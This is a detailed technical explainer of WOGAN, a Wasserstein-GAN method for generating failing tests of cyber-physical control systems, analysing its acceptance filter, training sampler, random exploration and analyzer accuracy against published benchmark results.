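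Because the threshold rises, the cutoff for each candidate depends on the earlier draws. This makes the procedure closer to drawing several candidates and keeping the best one, except that the number of draws varies. With a fixed threshold, the accepted candidates would follow the generator's distribution, restricted to candidates with estimates below the threshold.

WOGAN's rule saves draws by stopping early when a good candidate appears and continuing when all the candidates so far look poor. If estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best (lowest) of *n* estimates averages 1/(*n* + 1). The rule reaches an average of about 0.13 with an average of 4.4 draws, while a rule with a fixed number of draws would need about seven.

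No theorem guarantees that the accepted tests will fail, or that they will be spread evenly over all the tests that would. The filter cannot add a kind of failing test that the generator never produces. An even spread has to come from the generator's training, and the filter can make it less even if the analyzer is more accurate for some kinds of failure than for others.

### The threshold depends on the scale of the estimates

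The rule compares estimates with fixed numbers instead of with each other, so two analyzers that rank all candidates in the same order can filter very differently. If an analyzer never gives an estimate below 0.3, WOGAN needs at least seven draws for every test, even when the first candidate is the best the generator can produce. If an analyzer gives every candidate an estimate of 0.05 or less, WOGAN always runs the first candidate it draws.

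Between these extremes, the number of draws depends on the scale of the analyzer's estimates, even when the ranking of candidates stays the same. By the formula above, WOGAN would draw an average of about 2.5 candidates per test if the estimates were spread evenly from 0 to 0.3, 4.4 if they were spread from 0 to 1, and 9.4 if they were spread from 0.3 to 1. Estimates that are all too high make the filter stricter and increase the number of draws. This is better for the tester than estimates that are all too low, which weaken the filter and let poor candidates use up runs on the real system.

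Peltomäki and Porres inspected several of OGAN's robustness estimators by hand and found that the estimates often covered a much narrower range than 0 to 1. They already had two reasons for raising the threshold, which were that the estimates might have a high lower bound and that tests should be accepted reasonably fast. A rising threshold handles estimates that are too high, but it doesn't help when they are all too low.

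The multiplier determines how quickly the threshold rises. With 0.99 instead of 0.95, the first threshold would be 0.01, and a candidate with an estimate of 0.2 would not be accepted until the 23rd draw. For evenly spread estimates, the average number of draws would rise from 4.4 to about 9.3. Porres and colleagues reported good results with 0.95, and the group kept that value for both OGAN and WOGAN. The 2024 experiments don't vary it.

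### Sampling with and without the filter

After training, a tester can use the generator alone or keep the analyzer as a filter. Peltomäki and Porres compared the two options on 50 trained generators per benchmark. They collected 1,500 tests from each generator, or 300 for the AmbieGen roads, and measured the real robustness of every test. Filtering required more draws from the generator but the same number of runs of the system.

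The table gives the upper quantile scores, which three quarters of the tests stay at or below.

| Benchmark | Random tests | Generator without filter | Generator with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFC27 | 0.737 | 0.485 | 0.164 |
| AT1 | 0.445 | 0.308 | 0.130 |
| AT6, limit 35 | 0.892 | 0.655 | 0.086 |
| AT6, limit 50 | 0.892 | 0.696 | 0.121 |
| AT6, limit 65 | 0.892 | 0.696 | 0.127 |
| CC3 | 0.018 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
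| CC4 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| F16 | 0.113 | 0.076 | 0.066 |
| NN0.03 | 0.461 | 0.231 | 0.161 |
| NN0.04 | 0.488 | 0.298 | 0.204 |
| AmbieGen, 7 curvatures | 0.493 | 0.478 | 0.356 |
| AmbieGen, 9 curvatures | 0.430 | 0.415 | 0.339 |

On the strictest AT6 requirement, training the generator lowers the score from 0.892 to 0.655, and the filter then lowers it to 0.086, which is about 70% of the total improvement. The filter's share is larger on the AmbieGen roads in the table, because the generator alone is barely better than random sampling there. The generator contributes more than the filter for the neural magnet controller. On NN0.03, it accounts for 0.23 of the improvement and the filter for 0.07.

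For AmbieGen roads with five curvatures, the published upper score is 0.418 both with and without the filter. The unfiltered figure may be a copying error, since three other versions of WOGAN, also sampled without a filter, score about 0.54 on these roads.

WOGAN trained the generators behind both generator columns with the filter on, so the analyzer had already influenced which tests they learned from. The comparison therefore measures only what the filter adds when sampling from a finished generator. Training with a random or a perfect analyzer was a separate experiment. Peltomäki and Porres left out the BeamNG roads for lack of time, so the comparison doesn't cover the benchmark with by far the slowest simulation, where wasted runs lose the most time.

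The filter has less effect on the lower quantile score than on the upper one. On the fuel-control benchmark AFC27, the lower score falls from 0.071 to 0.063, while the upper score falls by two thirds. The acceptance rule partly explains the difference. If a quarter of the generator's candidates score 0.071 or less and the analyzer identifies them, the chance that ten draws include none of them is about 6% (0.75^10). WOGAN can therefore nearly always replace a bad candidate with a good one. It is less able to replace a good candidate with a better one, because it accepts any estimate of 0.05 or less on the first draw, even if the next candidate would get a 0. This matters a lot for AFC27, because the analyzer is inaccurate near 0 and the filter discards many failing tests.

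### The spike near 0.9

Without the filter, many of the tests on the strictest AT6 requirement have a robustness close to 0.9. Peltomäki and Porres don't know why. They suspect the training data, which always includes some high-robustness tests to preserve variety and may therefore push the generator toward both high and low robustness. But WOGAN trains the generator only on the lower half of the repository at first and on the lowest tenth by the end, so few tests near 0.9 should get into the training data.

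Another possible cause is the requirement itself. Its speed limit applies only if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute, so a test passes easily when the engine goes far above that. An engine peak of 4,600 gives a scaled robustness of (4,600 − 3,000)/1,800, or 0.89. The upper score of random tests is 0.892 for all three AT6 requirements, which have the same engine condition but different speed limits. This is consistent with engine speed determining the score for these tests. A failing test has to keep the engine below 3,000 for all 30 seconds, and one badly timed burst of throttle could raise an otherwise promising test's score to 0.9. A slightly inaccurate generator would then produce a mixture of very good and very bad tests.

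Whatever the cause, the filter removes such tests easily. A candidate with an estimate of 0.9 would have to remain the best for 45 draws before WOGAN ran it. Peltomäki and Porres also applied the filter to uniformly random tests for the same requirement, and it thinned out the high-robustness tests. They show this in a plot without quantile scores, so it isn't clear how close a filter on random tests would come to the full method.

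### Benchmarks where the filter makes no difference

On CC3, CC4 and F16, the generator ranks the same with and without the filter. Peltomäki and Porres say they don't know why, though they note that CC4 and F16 are hard for WOGAN to falsify. A simpler explanation is that the first threshold is too high for these benchmarks.

While evaluating OGAN, Peltomäki and Porres ran 10,000 random tests for CC4 and found a maximum robustness of about 0.008. An accurate analyzer would give every candidate an estimate far below 0.05, so WOGAN would always accept the first one. For CC3, three quarters of random tests score 0.018 or less, so WOGAN would also accept most candidates immediately. For F16, a quarter of the unfiltered generator's tests score 0.048 or less, and three quarters score 0.076 or less. With accurate estimates, WOGAN would accept more than a quarter of candidates on the first draw and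 need a third draw at most one time in 16.

If this explanation is right, a better analyzer wouldn't help on CC4, but a different acceptance rule might. Taking the best of ten candidates, or rescaling the robustness values to the range seen in the first 75 random tests, would still favor the lower estimates when all of them lie between 0.006 and 0.008. Neither change is certain to produce failures, because the analyzer would have to distinguish tests whose scores differ by a few thousandths.

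### The cost in variety

A filter that favors some candidates over others tends to make the accepted tests more alike. The effect is clearest on the benchmarks with only three numbers per test. On NN0.03, the diversity score falls from 0.841 without the filter to 0.663 with it. In a sample of 1,500 tests, that is a drop from about 1,260 clusters of similar tests to about 995. The filter increases the loss of diversity relative to random sampling from small to moderate on the scale Peltomäki and Porres use. On NN0.04 the score falls from 0.820 to 0.576, and on F16 from 0.567 to 0.520. The drops are smaller on the AmbieGen roads, for example from 0.377 to 0.362 with nine curvatures.

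Some loss is unavoidable because tests with low robustness occupy only part of the input space. Even an ideal generator that sampled evenly from all failing tests would score lower than random sampling. A tester may well prefer 995 clusters with lower robustness to 1,260 that include many safe tests.

Peltomäki and Porres conclude that the filter reduces diversity only slightly overall, but they rely partly on benchmarks where the diversity score would hardly fall even if diversity did. On these benchmarks, which have 11 or more numbers per test, the score is between 0.98 and 1 with or without the filter. On AT1 it rises slightly with the filter, from 0.980 to 0.999. Two tests count as similar only if all their numbers nearly match, which almost never happens by chance with 12 numbers. If a filter confined each of the 12 throttle and brake settings to half its range, the tests would occupy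 only 1/4,096 of the original space, but a sample of 1,500 would still score about 1.

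## How retraining moves the training data toward failing tests

The filter can only select from the candidates that the generator produces, so the generator has to improve as well. The generator learns by imitation, but a tester usually starts without any failing tests for it to imitate.

Random sampling rarely adds failing tests to the training data. In the OGAN paper, Peltomäki and Porres made 50 attempts to find a failure on the AT6 requirement with a speed limit of 50, running 300 random tests in each attempt. Only 8 attempts succeeded. At that rate, WOGAN's 75 initial random tests would include a failing test about 4% of the time.

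WOGAN therefore trains its generator on the best tests it has and replaces them as it finds better ones. Suppose the better half of the random tests have a robustness between 0.3 and 0.5. The generator learns to produce similar tests, with some variation. The analyzer picks the most promising candidates, and some turn out to have a robustness of 0.2. WOGAN adds these tests to the repository, and they gradually replace the worst earlier ones in the training data, so the generator's next candidates tend to resemble these new tests.

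This shift comes from the filter, which selects the generated candidates that WOGAN runs and stores, and the training data sampler, which selects the stored tests that the generator learns from. Every test that WOGAN runs stays in the repository, but the sampler makes a new selection for each batch, so a test that was good enough to be selected early in an experiment can be left out later.

Peltomäki and colleagues expected this process to reach failing tests if similar tests tend to get similar scores and the initial random tests are representative. They also said that a search without failures could indicate that the system has no faults, but this would be weak evidence. In the 2024 evaluation, WOGAN's finished generators produced no failing test for AT1, the transmission's speed limit, although holding the throttle fully open breaks it.

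The lane-keeping experiments with WOGAN show this drift. The score was the largest share of the car's body to leave its lane during a test, and a score above 95% counted as a failure. Each experiment lasted two hours and covered about 254 roads, the first 60 of them random. WOGAN's average score was 50% over the final 80% of the roads and 59% over the final 20%, so the earlier roads within that 80% must have averaged about 47%. Random search stayed flat, averaging 25% and 26% over the same two portions. WOGAN's roads kept getting harder for the car until the end, but a typical one was still far from making it fail.

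### Which tests are eligible

In the 2024 version, the generator learns from the tests with the lowest robustness, which make up a share *Q* of the repository:

*Q* = 0.4*R* + 0.1

*R* is the fraction of the execution budget that remains. It falls from 1 when training starts to 0 when the budget runs out, so the lower half of the tests is eligible at first and only the lowest tenth at the end. Peltomäki and Porres describe *R* this way in their text, but their pseudocode divides the number of remaining runs by 75, the number of initial random tests. With a budget of 1,500, that would make *R* 19 and *Q* 7.7 in the first round, but *Q* is a share and cannot exceed 1. The numbers below therefore use the description in the text.

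| Tests run so far | *R* | *Q* | Eligible tests (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 37 |
| 500 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 190 |
| 750 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 233 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 240 |
| 1,250 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 213 |
| 1,500 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 150 |

The number of eligible tests grows at first because the repository grows faster than the share shrinks. During this time, WOGAN drops an old test from the training data only if it finds enough better ones. The number peaks at about 242, after about 930 tests. From then on, WOGAN drops old tests even if it finds nothing better.

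In a 300-run experiment, the number of eligible tests starts at 37, peaks at about 56 and ends at 30. A batch has 32 tests, which is always more than half the number eligible. In the longer experiments, a batch can be as little as 13% of the eligible tests, so how the sampler chooses among them matters more.

Because *Q* is a share of the tests, the sampler works on any robustness scale, unlike the filter's acceptance threshold. Using a share also means the generator learns from the best tests so far, whether or not they fail. If fewer than 150 tests have failed by the end of a 1,500-run experiment, the generator is still learning partly from tests that only came close to failing.

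### How the sampler fills a batch

The sampler sorts the eligible tests by robustness into ten bins of equal width, from 0 to the highest robustness among them. If the highest is 0.30, the first bin covers 0 to 0.03 and the tenth covers 0.27 to 0.30. The first bin has a weight of 10, the second 9, and so on down to 1. Empty bins have a weight of 0, and so does an eleventh bin, the sink, which holds all the ineligible tests. For each place in the batch, the sampler draws a bin with a probability proportional to its weight and moves a random test from that bin into the batch.

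If every bin contains tests, the ten weights add up to 55. A draw then picks the first bin with probability 10/55, or 18%, and the tenth with probability 1/55, or about 2%. About 23 of the 32 tests come from the lower five bins, as long as those don't run out. Early in an experiment, the lowest bins may be empty. If the first four are empty, the fifth has the highest weight, 6 out of 21, and a draw picks it with probability 29%.

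Because the sampler picks a bin before it picks a test, a rare good test gets into almost every training batch. If the first bin contains a single failing test and the others contain many tests, the chance that all 32 draws miss that bin is only about 0.2%. The test can't appear twice in the same batch, so it never makes up more than 1/32 of the batch. This gives some protection against a generator that repeats the one good test it has seen.

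If the sampler draws a bin whose tests are all already in the batch, it moves up to the next bin that still has tests. The sink follows the tenth bin, so ineligible tests can enter the batch. This is most likely when eligible tests are few relative to the batch size, as in the first rounds. It may be one source of the high-robustness tests that Peltomäki and Porres suspect of causing the spike near 0.9 on AT6.

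With 233 tests eligible, a batch could easily miss one that WOGAN has just run, so the sampler considers new tests before it fills the rest of the batch. It draws a bin for each new test, using the same weights, and includes the test if its own bin is the same or lower-numbered. When all ten bins are occupied, the chance of getting in this way is 100% for a new test in the first bin, 82% for the second, 38% for the fifth and 2% for the tenth. A new test in the sink never gets in this way.

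The published rule doesn't cover the case where the share of tests that have failed exceeds *Q*. The highest robustness among the eligible tests is then 0, so the ten bins between 0 and that maximum have no width. The sensible solution would be to choose among the failing tests at random.

The sampler also selects tests without regard to where they lie in the input space. If 90 of 100 failing roads are variations of the same road, then about nine in ten of the failing roads in a batch will be too. Peltomäki and Porres deliberately don't reward dissimilarity, so the tester doesn't have to define a measure of it for each system. They rely on the Wasserstein network to reproduce the variety in its training data. But the network can't be expected to restore variety that the data has lost. When WOGAN finds a family of failing tests early, the generator proposes more tests of that kind, the filter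 accepts them, and they make up a growing part of the repository.

### The weighting in the first version

The 2022 version made all tests eligible and used ten fixed bins, each covering a tenth of the range from 0 to 1. It weighted them with a sigmoid function:

weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x + α)))

Here x depends on the bin, and α rises from 0 to 3 over the experiment. Peltomäki and colleagues wanted safe tests to have a fair chance early on and very little chance later. In the printed formula, however, the sigmoid gets closer to 1 for every bin as α grows, so the weights become more equal. A minus sign in front of α would have the intended effect, so the plus sign is probably a misprint.

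Fixed bins worked for lane keeping, where scores cover the whole range from 0 to 1. They would have failed on CC4, where robustness stays close to 0, because every test would have landed in the same bin and the sampler would have chosen uniformly among all of them. The 2024 version avoids this by making only a share of the tests eligible and fitting the bins to their scores.

### Random exploration

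The generator and the analyzer affect each other's training data. The generator imitates tests that the filter accepted, the filter relies on the analyzer's estimates, and the analyzer learns mostly from tests that the generator proposed.

Retraining corrects some of the resulting mistakes. If the analyzer's estimate for a candidate is much too low, WOGAN is likely to run the candidate, measure its real robustness and add the result to the training data. Peltomäki and Porres expected this kind of feedback to make generated tests more useful than random ones for training OGAN's robustness estimator. But if the estimate for a failing test is much too high, WOGAN will probably never run that test, and the mistake can persist.

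Random exploration adds tests that the generator didn't produce. In the 1,500-run experiments, WOGAN ran a uniformly random test instead of a generated one with probability 0.21. These tests skip the filter, so a bad estimate can't block them. Together with the initial 75 tests, they make up about 374 of the 1,500, or a quarter. In the 300-run experiments, the initial 75 tests are a quarter of the budget, and Peltomäki and Porres set the probability of a random test to 0.

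Suppose a family of failing tests occupies a thousandth of the input space, far from anything the generator produces. The chance of hitting it at least once is about 7% with 75 random tests and 31% with 374. A single hit could change what the generator learns, because the test would have a robustness of 0 and, if failures were still rare, nearly every later batch would include it.

When the budget is large, spreading out the random tests also lets WOGAN start training after 75 tests instead of 375, which gives the generator more rounds to improve.

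Exploration uses about a fifth of the runs after the start on tests that are mostly far from failing. This did little harm in OGAN, which explores in the same way: its success rates within the first 300 runs were about the same with an exploration probability of 0.21 as with 0. No published experiment compares WOGAN with and without exploration.

How the random tests are spread seems to matter less. Peltomäki and Porres also started OGAN with a Latin hypercube sample, which divides the range of each input into equal slices and takes one value from each slice. They found a marked difference on only one of 14 requirements, AT1, where OGAN succeeded in 70% of runs instead of 82%. The p-value was 0.014, but with 14 comparisons one such result could easily be due to chance.

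### Removing the sampler

To test the sampler, Peltomäki and Porres trained 50 generators per benchmark on batches drawn uniformly from the whole repository. They used the filter during training but not when sampling the finished generators. The table compares the upper quantile scores with those of random tests and of the standard generator, which was also sampled without the filter.

| Benchmark | Random tests | Generator trained on uniform batches | Generator trained with the sampler |
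|---|---|---|---|
| AFC27 | 0.737 | 0.531 | 0.485 |
| AT1 | 0.445 | 0.345 | 0.308 |
| AT6, limit 35 | 0.892 | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| AT6, limit 50 | 0.892 | 0.796 | 0.696 |
| AT6, limit 65 | 0.892 | 0.789 | 0.696 |
| CC3 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.011 |
| F16 | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.076 |
| NN0.03 | 0.461 | 0.247 | 0.231 |
| NN0.04 | 0.488 | 0.298 | 0.298 |
| AmbieGen, 7 curvatures | 0.493 | 0.479 | 0.478 |
| AmbieGen, 9 curvatures | 0.430 | 0.417 | 0.415 |

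The generator trained on uniform batches ranked worse on 7 of the 13 benchmarks and equal on the other 6. The sampler helps most on AT6, where, with a limit of 35, it accounts for 0.149 of the total improvement of 0.237. The result on AFC27 is less certain because the two generators' scores overlap by the criterion used for the ranking. The generator trained on uniform batches ranks lower there only because it lost to a third version, which had a perfect analyzer.

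Even without the sampler, the generators outranked random tests on 9 of the 13 benchmarks. On NN0.03, they achieved almost all of the improvement. Peltomäki and Porres attribute this to the filter. By the end of a 1,500-run experiment, about three quarters of the repository consists of tests that the analyzer predicted would do well, so even choosing uniformly from it gives the generator better examples than random sampling would. Peltomäki and Porres expect that removing both the sampler and the trained analyzer would reduce the results to the level of random tests, but they didn't try it.

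On the AmbieGen roads, the kind of batch made hardly any difference, perhaps because a 300-run experiment allows so few generator updates.

The sampler can also reduce variety. On F16, the diversity score was 0.734 with uniform batches and 0.567 with the sampler. In a sample of 1,500 tests, that is about 1,100 clusters compared with 850. The score fell from 0.936 to 0.841 on NN0.03 and to 0.820 on NN0.04. Peltomäki and Porres don't consider these differences large, and they point out that even slightly lower robustness is likely to reduce diversity when a test has only three numbers. But the two versions had the same rank for robustness on these benchmarks, so the sampler reduced variety there without a clear benefit.

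### Training on random tests instead

Uniform batches still contain tests that earlier generators proposed. In an experiment with OGAN, Peltomäki and Porres removed all generated tests from the training data. OGAN's generator trains against the robustness estimator instead of imitating stored tests, so they were investigating which tests the estimator should learn from.

In the standard, adaptive version, every test the generator proposed after the initial 75 went into the estimator's training data. The nonadaptive version ran two tests per round, a random one to train the estimator and a generated one used only to look for a failure. Failures among the random tests didn't count as successes.

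Both versions had a budget of 300 executions, but each pair of tests in the nonadaptive version counted as one execution. This gave both estimators the same amount of training data but allowed the nonadaptive version up to 525 real runs. The table shows the share of 50 attempts that found a failure, next to the results of an ordinary random search with 300 tests.

| Requirement | Adaptive OGAN | Nonadaptive OGAN | Random search |
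|---|---|---|---|
| ATX2 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| AT6, speed below 80 for 30 seconds if the engine stays below 4,500 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| F16 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| PM | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| NN0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| AT1 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

Neither version ever broke CC4, and both succeeded in at least 88% of attempts on the seven remaining requirements.

Adaptive training made the biggest difference on ATX2. Few random tests come close to holding the car's speed between 50 and 60 for 20 seconds, so an estimator trained on them probably learns little about how to do it. The result was similar when the random tests came from Latin hypercube sampling, with success rates of 0.56 for the adaptive version and 0.02 for the nonadaptive one.

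The AT6 result is less impressive because random search did almost as well as adaptive OGAN. The nonadaptive version's random training tests must therefore often have included failures, but these weren't counted. Although the experiment shows that training on random data produced a worse generator for this requirement, a tester running the nonadaptive version would still have found many of the failures.

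On AT1, the nonadaptive version did better. The difference between 0.90 and 0.82 is well within the margin of error, but with Latin hypercube sampling the rates were 0.90 and 0.70, with a p-value of 0.02. One possible reason is that AT1 has a simple pattern, since more throttle and less brake generally mean more speed. Random tests from the whole input space may be enough for the estimator to learn this. The nonadaptive version was also allowed up to twice as many real runs per round, so its better result on AT1 doesn't show that it needs fewer runs. The extra runs also make its worse results on the other requirements stronger evidence against it.

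### When the score has only a few values

The shift toward failing tests depends on small improvements, so it can stall if the score doesn't reflect them. For example, the pacemaker requirement allows 8 to 15 paces. If the device delivers *n* paces, the unscaled robustness is the smaller of 15 − *n* and *n* − 8, which is 3 for 11 or 12 paces, 2 for 10 or 13, and 1 for 9 or 14. A setting that barely produces a ninth pace gets the same score as one that produces it easily, although the first is closer to failure.

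Peltomäki and Porres describe how this could trap WOGAN. If all the eligible tests have the same robustness, the generator learns to produce more tests with that robustness and may never improve. The analyzer, trained on little else, probably can't recognize a better candidate, so the filter is unlikely to select one even if the generator produces it. The sampler's bins don't help because they can't separate tests with equal scores.

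Such requirements remain in use. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, still list the pacemaker among the competition's benchmarks. (Kaya and Porres's new entry in that competition, GLLMPro, has no generator to retrain, and instead gives a language model the scores of earlier tests and asks it for new ones.)

WOGAN's stall is a prediction, because the 2024 evaluation did not include the pacemaker. OGAN did far better than random search on the pacemaker, so a learned robustness estimator can be useful even when the score is coarse. OGAN may have an advantage here because its generator follows the slope of the estimator, a neural network that can vary smoothly between two scores even if the real system never produces a score between them. WOGAN's generator is trained only to imitate the tests in its batches, and when tests have equal scores, its training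 does not favor those closest to failure.

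## How accurate the analyzer has to be

WOGAN uses the analyzer both to choose tests during training and to filter the finished generator's tests. The analyzer no longer learns when it filters, so it can repeatedly reject the same kind of failing test. Training works tolerably well even when the analyzer's estimates are random. The final filter is more sensitive to bad estimates, and on the fuel-control benchmark it made WOGAN worse than random testing at finding failures.

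### Training with random guesses and with perfect estimates

To see how much accuracy matters during training, Peltomäki and Porres replaced the learned analyzer with two alternatives in turn. One gave every candidate a random number between 0 and 1, so the acceptance rule still drew several candidates per test but chose among them at random. The other was a perfect analyzer, which ran each candidate on the system under test and returned the real robustness. These extra runs didn't count toward the execution budget. A perfect analyzer is no use in practice, because the filter is meant to avoid runs, but it indicates how much WOGAN's generator could gain from better estimates.

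They trained 50 generators of each version on every benchmark except the BeamNG roads and sampled the finished generators without a filter. The table gives the upper quantile scores.

| Benchmark | Random guesses | Learned analyzer | Perfect analyzer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFC27 | 0.591 | 0.485 | 0.674 |
| AT1 | 0.328 | 0.308 | 0.307 |
| AT6, limit 35 | 0.727 | 0.655 | 0.668 |
| AT6, limit 50 | 0.715 | 0.696 | 0.694 |
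| AT6, limit 65 | 0.67 | 0.696 | 0.689 |
| CC3 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| F16 | 0.078 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| NN0.03 | 0.227 | 0.231 | 0.228 |
| NN0.04 | 0.280 | 0.298 | 0.300 |
| AmbieGen, 7 curvatures | 0.485 | 0.478 | 0.482 |
| AmbieGen, 9 curvatures | 0.426 | 0.415 | 0.419 |

The version with random guesses ranked worse than the standard one on the three AT6 requirements and never ranked better. The version with the perfect analyzer ranked the same as the standard one on every benchmark.

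On AT6, the harm from random guessing shows mainly in the lower quantile score:

| AT6 speed limit | Random tests | Generator trained with random guesses | Generator trained with perfect analyzer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.539 | 0.158 | 0.060 |
| 50 | 0.535 | 0.220 | 0.120 |
| 65 | 0.531 | 0.20 | 0.111 |

Random guesses still gave almost four fifths of the improvement that perfect estimates gave. Peltomäki and Porres attribute this to the training data sampler, which favors the best tests WOGAN has run, even when WOGAN picked them using random guesses.

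They conclude that the learned analyzer is already good enough for training. Another possibility is that other parts of WOGAN, such as the small number of generator updates or the lenient acceptance rule, prevent the generator from benefiting from better estimates.

"Equal rank" is also a loose standard. Two versions tie on a quantile score if their ranges, from one standard deviation below the mean to one above, overlap. But the standard deviation measures how much the 50 generators differ from each other, and the uncertainty about their mean is about seven times smaller. On AFC27, the mean upper score is 0.674 (standard deviation 0.09) with the perfect analyzer and 0.485 (standard deviation 0.13) with the learned one. The ranges overlap, so the versions tie, even though the difference between the means is more than eight times its standard error. Perfect estimates therefore produced a worse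 upper score on this benchmark, though they produced a slightly better lower score, 0.062 compared with 0.071.

For the neural magnet controller, random guessing may be better than the learned analyzer. Its upper scores are about the same or slightly better, and its tests are more varied. On NN0.03, the diversity score is 0.927 with random guesses and 0.841 with the learned analyzer.

Accuracy may still matter for the final filter, which Peltomäki and Porres switched off when they scored these generators. They also didn't compare how many failures each version found during training. A tester who mainly wants failures from training runs could lose more from random guesses than the table suggests.

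### How the filter lost failures in fuel control

The fuel-control requirement AFC27 says that after a sharp change of throttle, the deviation from a reference value must stay under 0.008. Peltomäki and Porres drew samples of 1,500 tests and counted how many of the 50 samples contained at least one failing test:

| Source of the tests | Falsification rate |
|---|---|
| Generator without the filter | 0.96 |
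| Uniformly random tests | 0.90 |
| Generator with the filter | 0.42 |

The generator could produce failing tests, so Peltomäki and Porres blame the filter. They say the analyzer is not accurate enough when the true robustness is close to 0.

WOGAN's acceptance rule accepts an estimate of 0 at any threshold, so with perfect estimates WOGAN would run every failing candidate it drew. It also draws at least one candidate for each test it runs, so a perfect filter could only raise the falsification rate. WOGAN discards a failing candidate only when another candidate gets a lower estimate. The learned analyzer must therefore have rated many failing tests as safer than tests that passed.

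The problem was worse in some of the 50 samples than in others, and each sample came from a different generator and analyzer. The published falsification diversity, which seems to count clusters of failing tests, averages 2.2 per filtered sample and 2.7 per random one. Of the filtered samples, 58% had no failures, whereas an average of 2.2 would leave only about 11% without any if failures were scattered at random. A minority of the analyzers must have let through a good number of failures while most let through none, and a tester who trains a single analyzer can't tell beforehand which kind it is.

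Yet the filter improved both quantile scores on AFC27. The way robustness is scaled probably explains how typical scores could fall while failures disappeared. A throttle change counts as a sharp rise if the throttle starts below 8.8 and exceeds 40 within 0.05 seconds. Take two tests that differ in a single step:

- The throttle jumps from 9 to 45. It starts 0.2 too high to count as a sharp rise, so the limit on the deviation never applies. The robustness is 0.2, and dividing by the largest possible margin, 61.2 − 8.8 = 52.4, gives a score of 0.004.
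- The throttle jumps from 8 to 45. This is a sharp rise, and the deviation now decides the outcome. If it reaches 0.002, the robustness is 0.006, and dividing by 0.008 gives a score of 0.75.

The first test looks like a near miss even though it never triggers the limit it is supposed to test, while the second triggers the limit but looks safe. A test also needs a sharp change to fail, so the tests most similar to a failing one often have scores around 0.75. A network that has seen few failures will tend to give a failing test a similar score, so the filter will prefer harmless tests like the first.

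No published experiment tests this explanation, but it fits the odd result with the perfect analyzer. Perfect estimates would steer the generator toward real failures, and its slightly inaccurate imitations of them would often combine a sharp change with a tolerable deviation. That would explain why the best scores fell and the upper quantile rose. If the explanation is right, a better network would help only partly, because the score itself is misleading, and a tester might do better to rewrite the robustness function for this requirement.

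### What OGAN's estimator got wrong

Peltomäki and Porres didn't publish error figures for WOGAN's analyzer, but they measured the error of OGAN's robustness estimator, which has almost the same design. The most common scores would have dominated a random validation set, so they built a balanced one. For each requirement, they ran 10,000 random tests, divided the range from 0 to the highest robustness they observed into ten equal intervals, and put 25 tests from each nonempty interval into the set. They then computed the mean absolute error of 50 estimators, each taken from the end of an attempt to find a failure within 300 tests.

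The table sets the errors beside OGAN's success rates in the same attempts.

| Requirement | Mean absolute error | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| CC4 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| F16 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| AT1 | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| PM | 0.14 | 0.92 |
| ATX2 | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| NN0.03 | 0.24 | 0.98 |
| NN0.04 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| AFC27 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| AT6, limit 35 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| AT6, limit 50 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

Most of these errors are large. If all ten intervals contain tests, always guessing the middle of the range would give an average error of about a quarter of the range, or 0.25 at most. The AFC27 and AT6 estimators did no better than such a constant guess, yet OGAN found a failure in every attempt.

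Peltomäki and Porres conclude that the estimators are poor models of the whole input space but good enough in the regions of low robustness. Robustness on CC4 never exceeds about 0.008, so an error that rounds to 0.00 may still be large relative to that range. On requirements that OGAN breaks quickly, the estimator gets little training before the attempt ends. For example, an attempt on AFC27 took 77 runs on average, and the first 75 were random. CC3 had the largest error, 0.46, because the initial random tests usually contained a failure, so most of its estimators were never trained.

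OGAN succeeds quickly on AFC27, and the OGAN paper suggests that failing inputs are easy to learn there. WOGAN's filter fails on the same requirement, perhaps because its task is harder. OGAN needs only one failure and can retrain its estimator after each miss. Its generator also trains directly toward low estimates, which could push the throttle steps to extremes where failures are more common. WOGAN's final filter has to pick failing tests from whatever the generator produces, using estimates that stay fixed.

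### Why order matters more than average error

The narrow range of OGAN's estimates produces large average errors but can leave the order of the tests intact. Consider two hypothetical analyzers:

| True robustness | Analyzer A | Analyzer B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.26 | 0.08 |

Analyzer B has less than a third of A's average error. But if the queue contains all four tests, A selects the failing one and B selects a passing one. The only drawback of A's inflated estimates is that they require extra draws. WOGAN needs ten draws before it accepts an estimate of 0.40, which takes milliseconds for a throttle signal.

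The analyzer's errors on safe tests hardly matter, because WOGAN will usually reject a test whether its estimate is 0.7 or 0.9. With ten candidates per run, half of the tests WOGAN selects come from the 7% of the generator's output with the lowest estimates. Serious errors there can make WOGAN select the wrong tests while barely changing the analyzer's average error.

It would therefore be more useful to judge a finished analyzer's accuracy by both how many tests with low estimates fail and whether known failing tests get lower estimates than passing ones. On AFC27, the first check alone would show that the filter finds few failures, and the second that it rejects failures the generator had produced.

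### Estimates that are too low and too high

During training, the analyzer tends to correct an estimate that is much too low, because WOGAN runs the test and the analyzer learns from the result. A single result among 1,000 has little influence on each update, so if the generator keeps proposing similar tests, WOGAN may run several of them before the estimates rise enough.

This feedback can be essential, as OGAN's near-total failure on ATX2 without it suggests.

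An estimate that is much too high has no such remedy. Suppose a failing test gets an estimate of 0.5. WOGAN will discard it without running it whenever the same search finds a candidate with a lower estimate, so it never detects the failure. The error can also reinforce itself. If WOGAN runs none of the tests in a family of failures, none of them enter the repository, and the generator isn't trained to produce more. As training moves the generator toward other tests, that family becomes rarer among the candidates, and WOGAN has even fewer chances to correct the error.

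The analyzer may still improve if WOGAN runs a similar test with a lower estimate, or if random exploration produces a test from the family, but neither is certain to happen.

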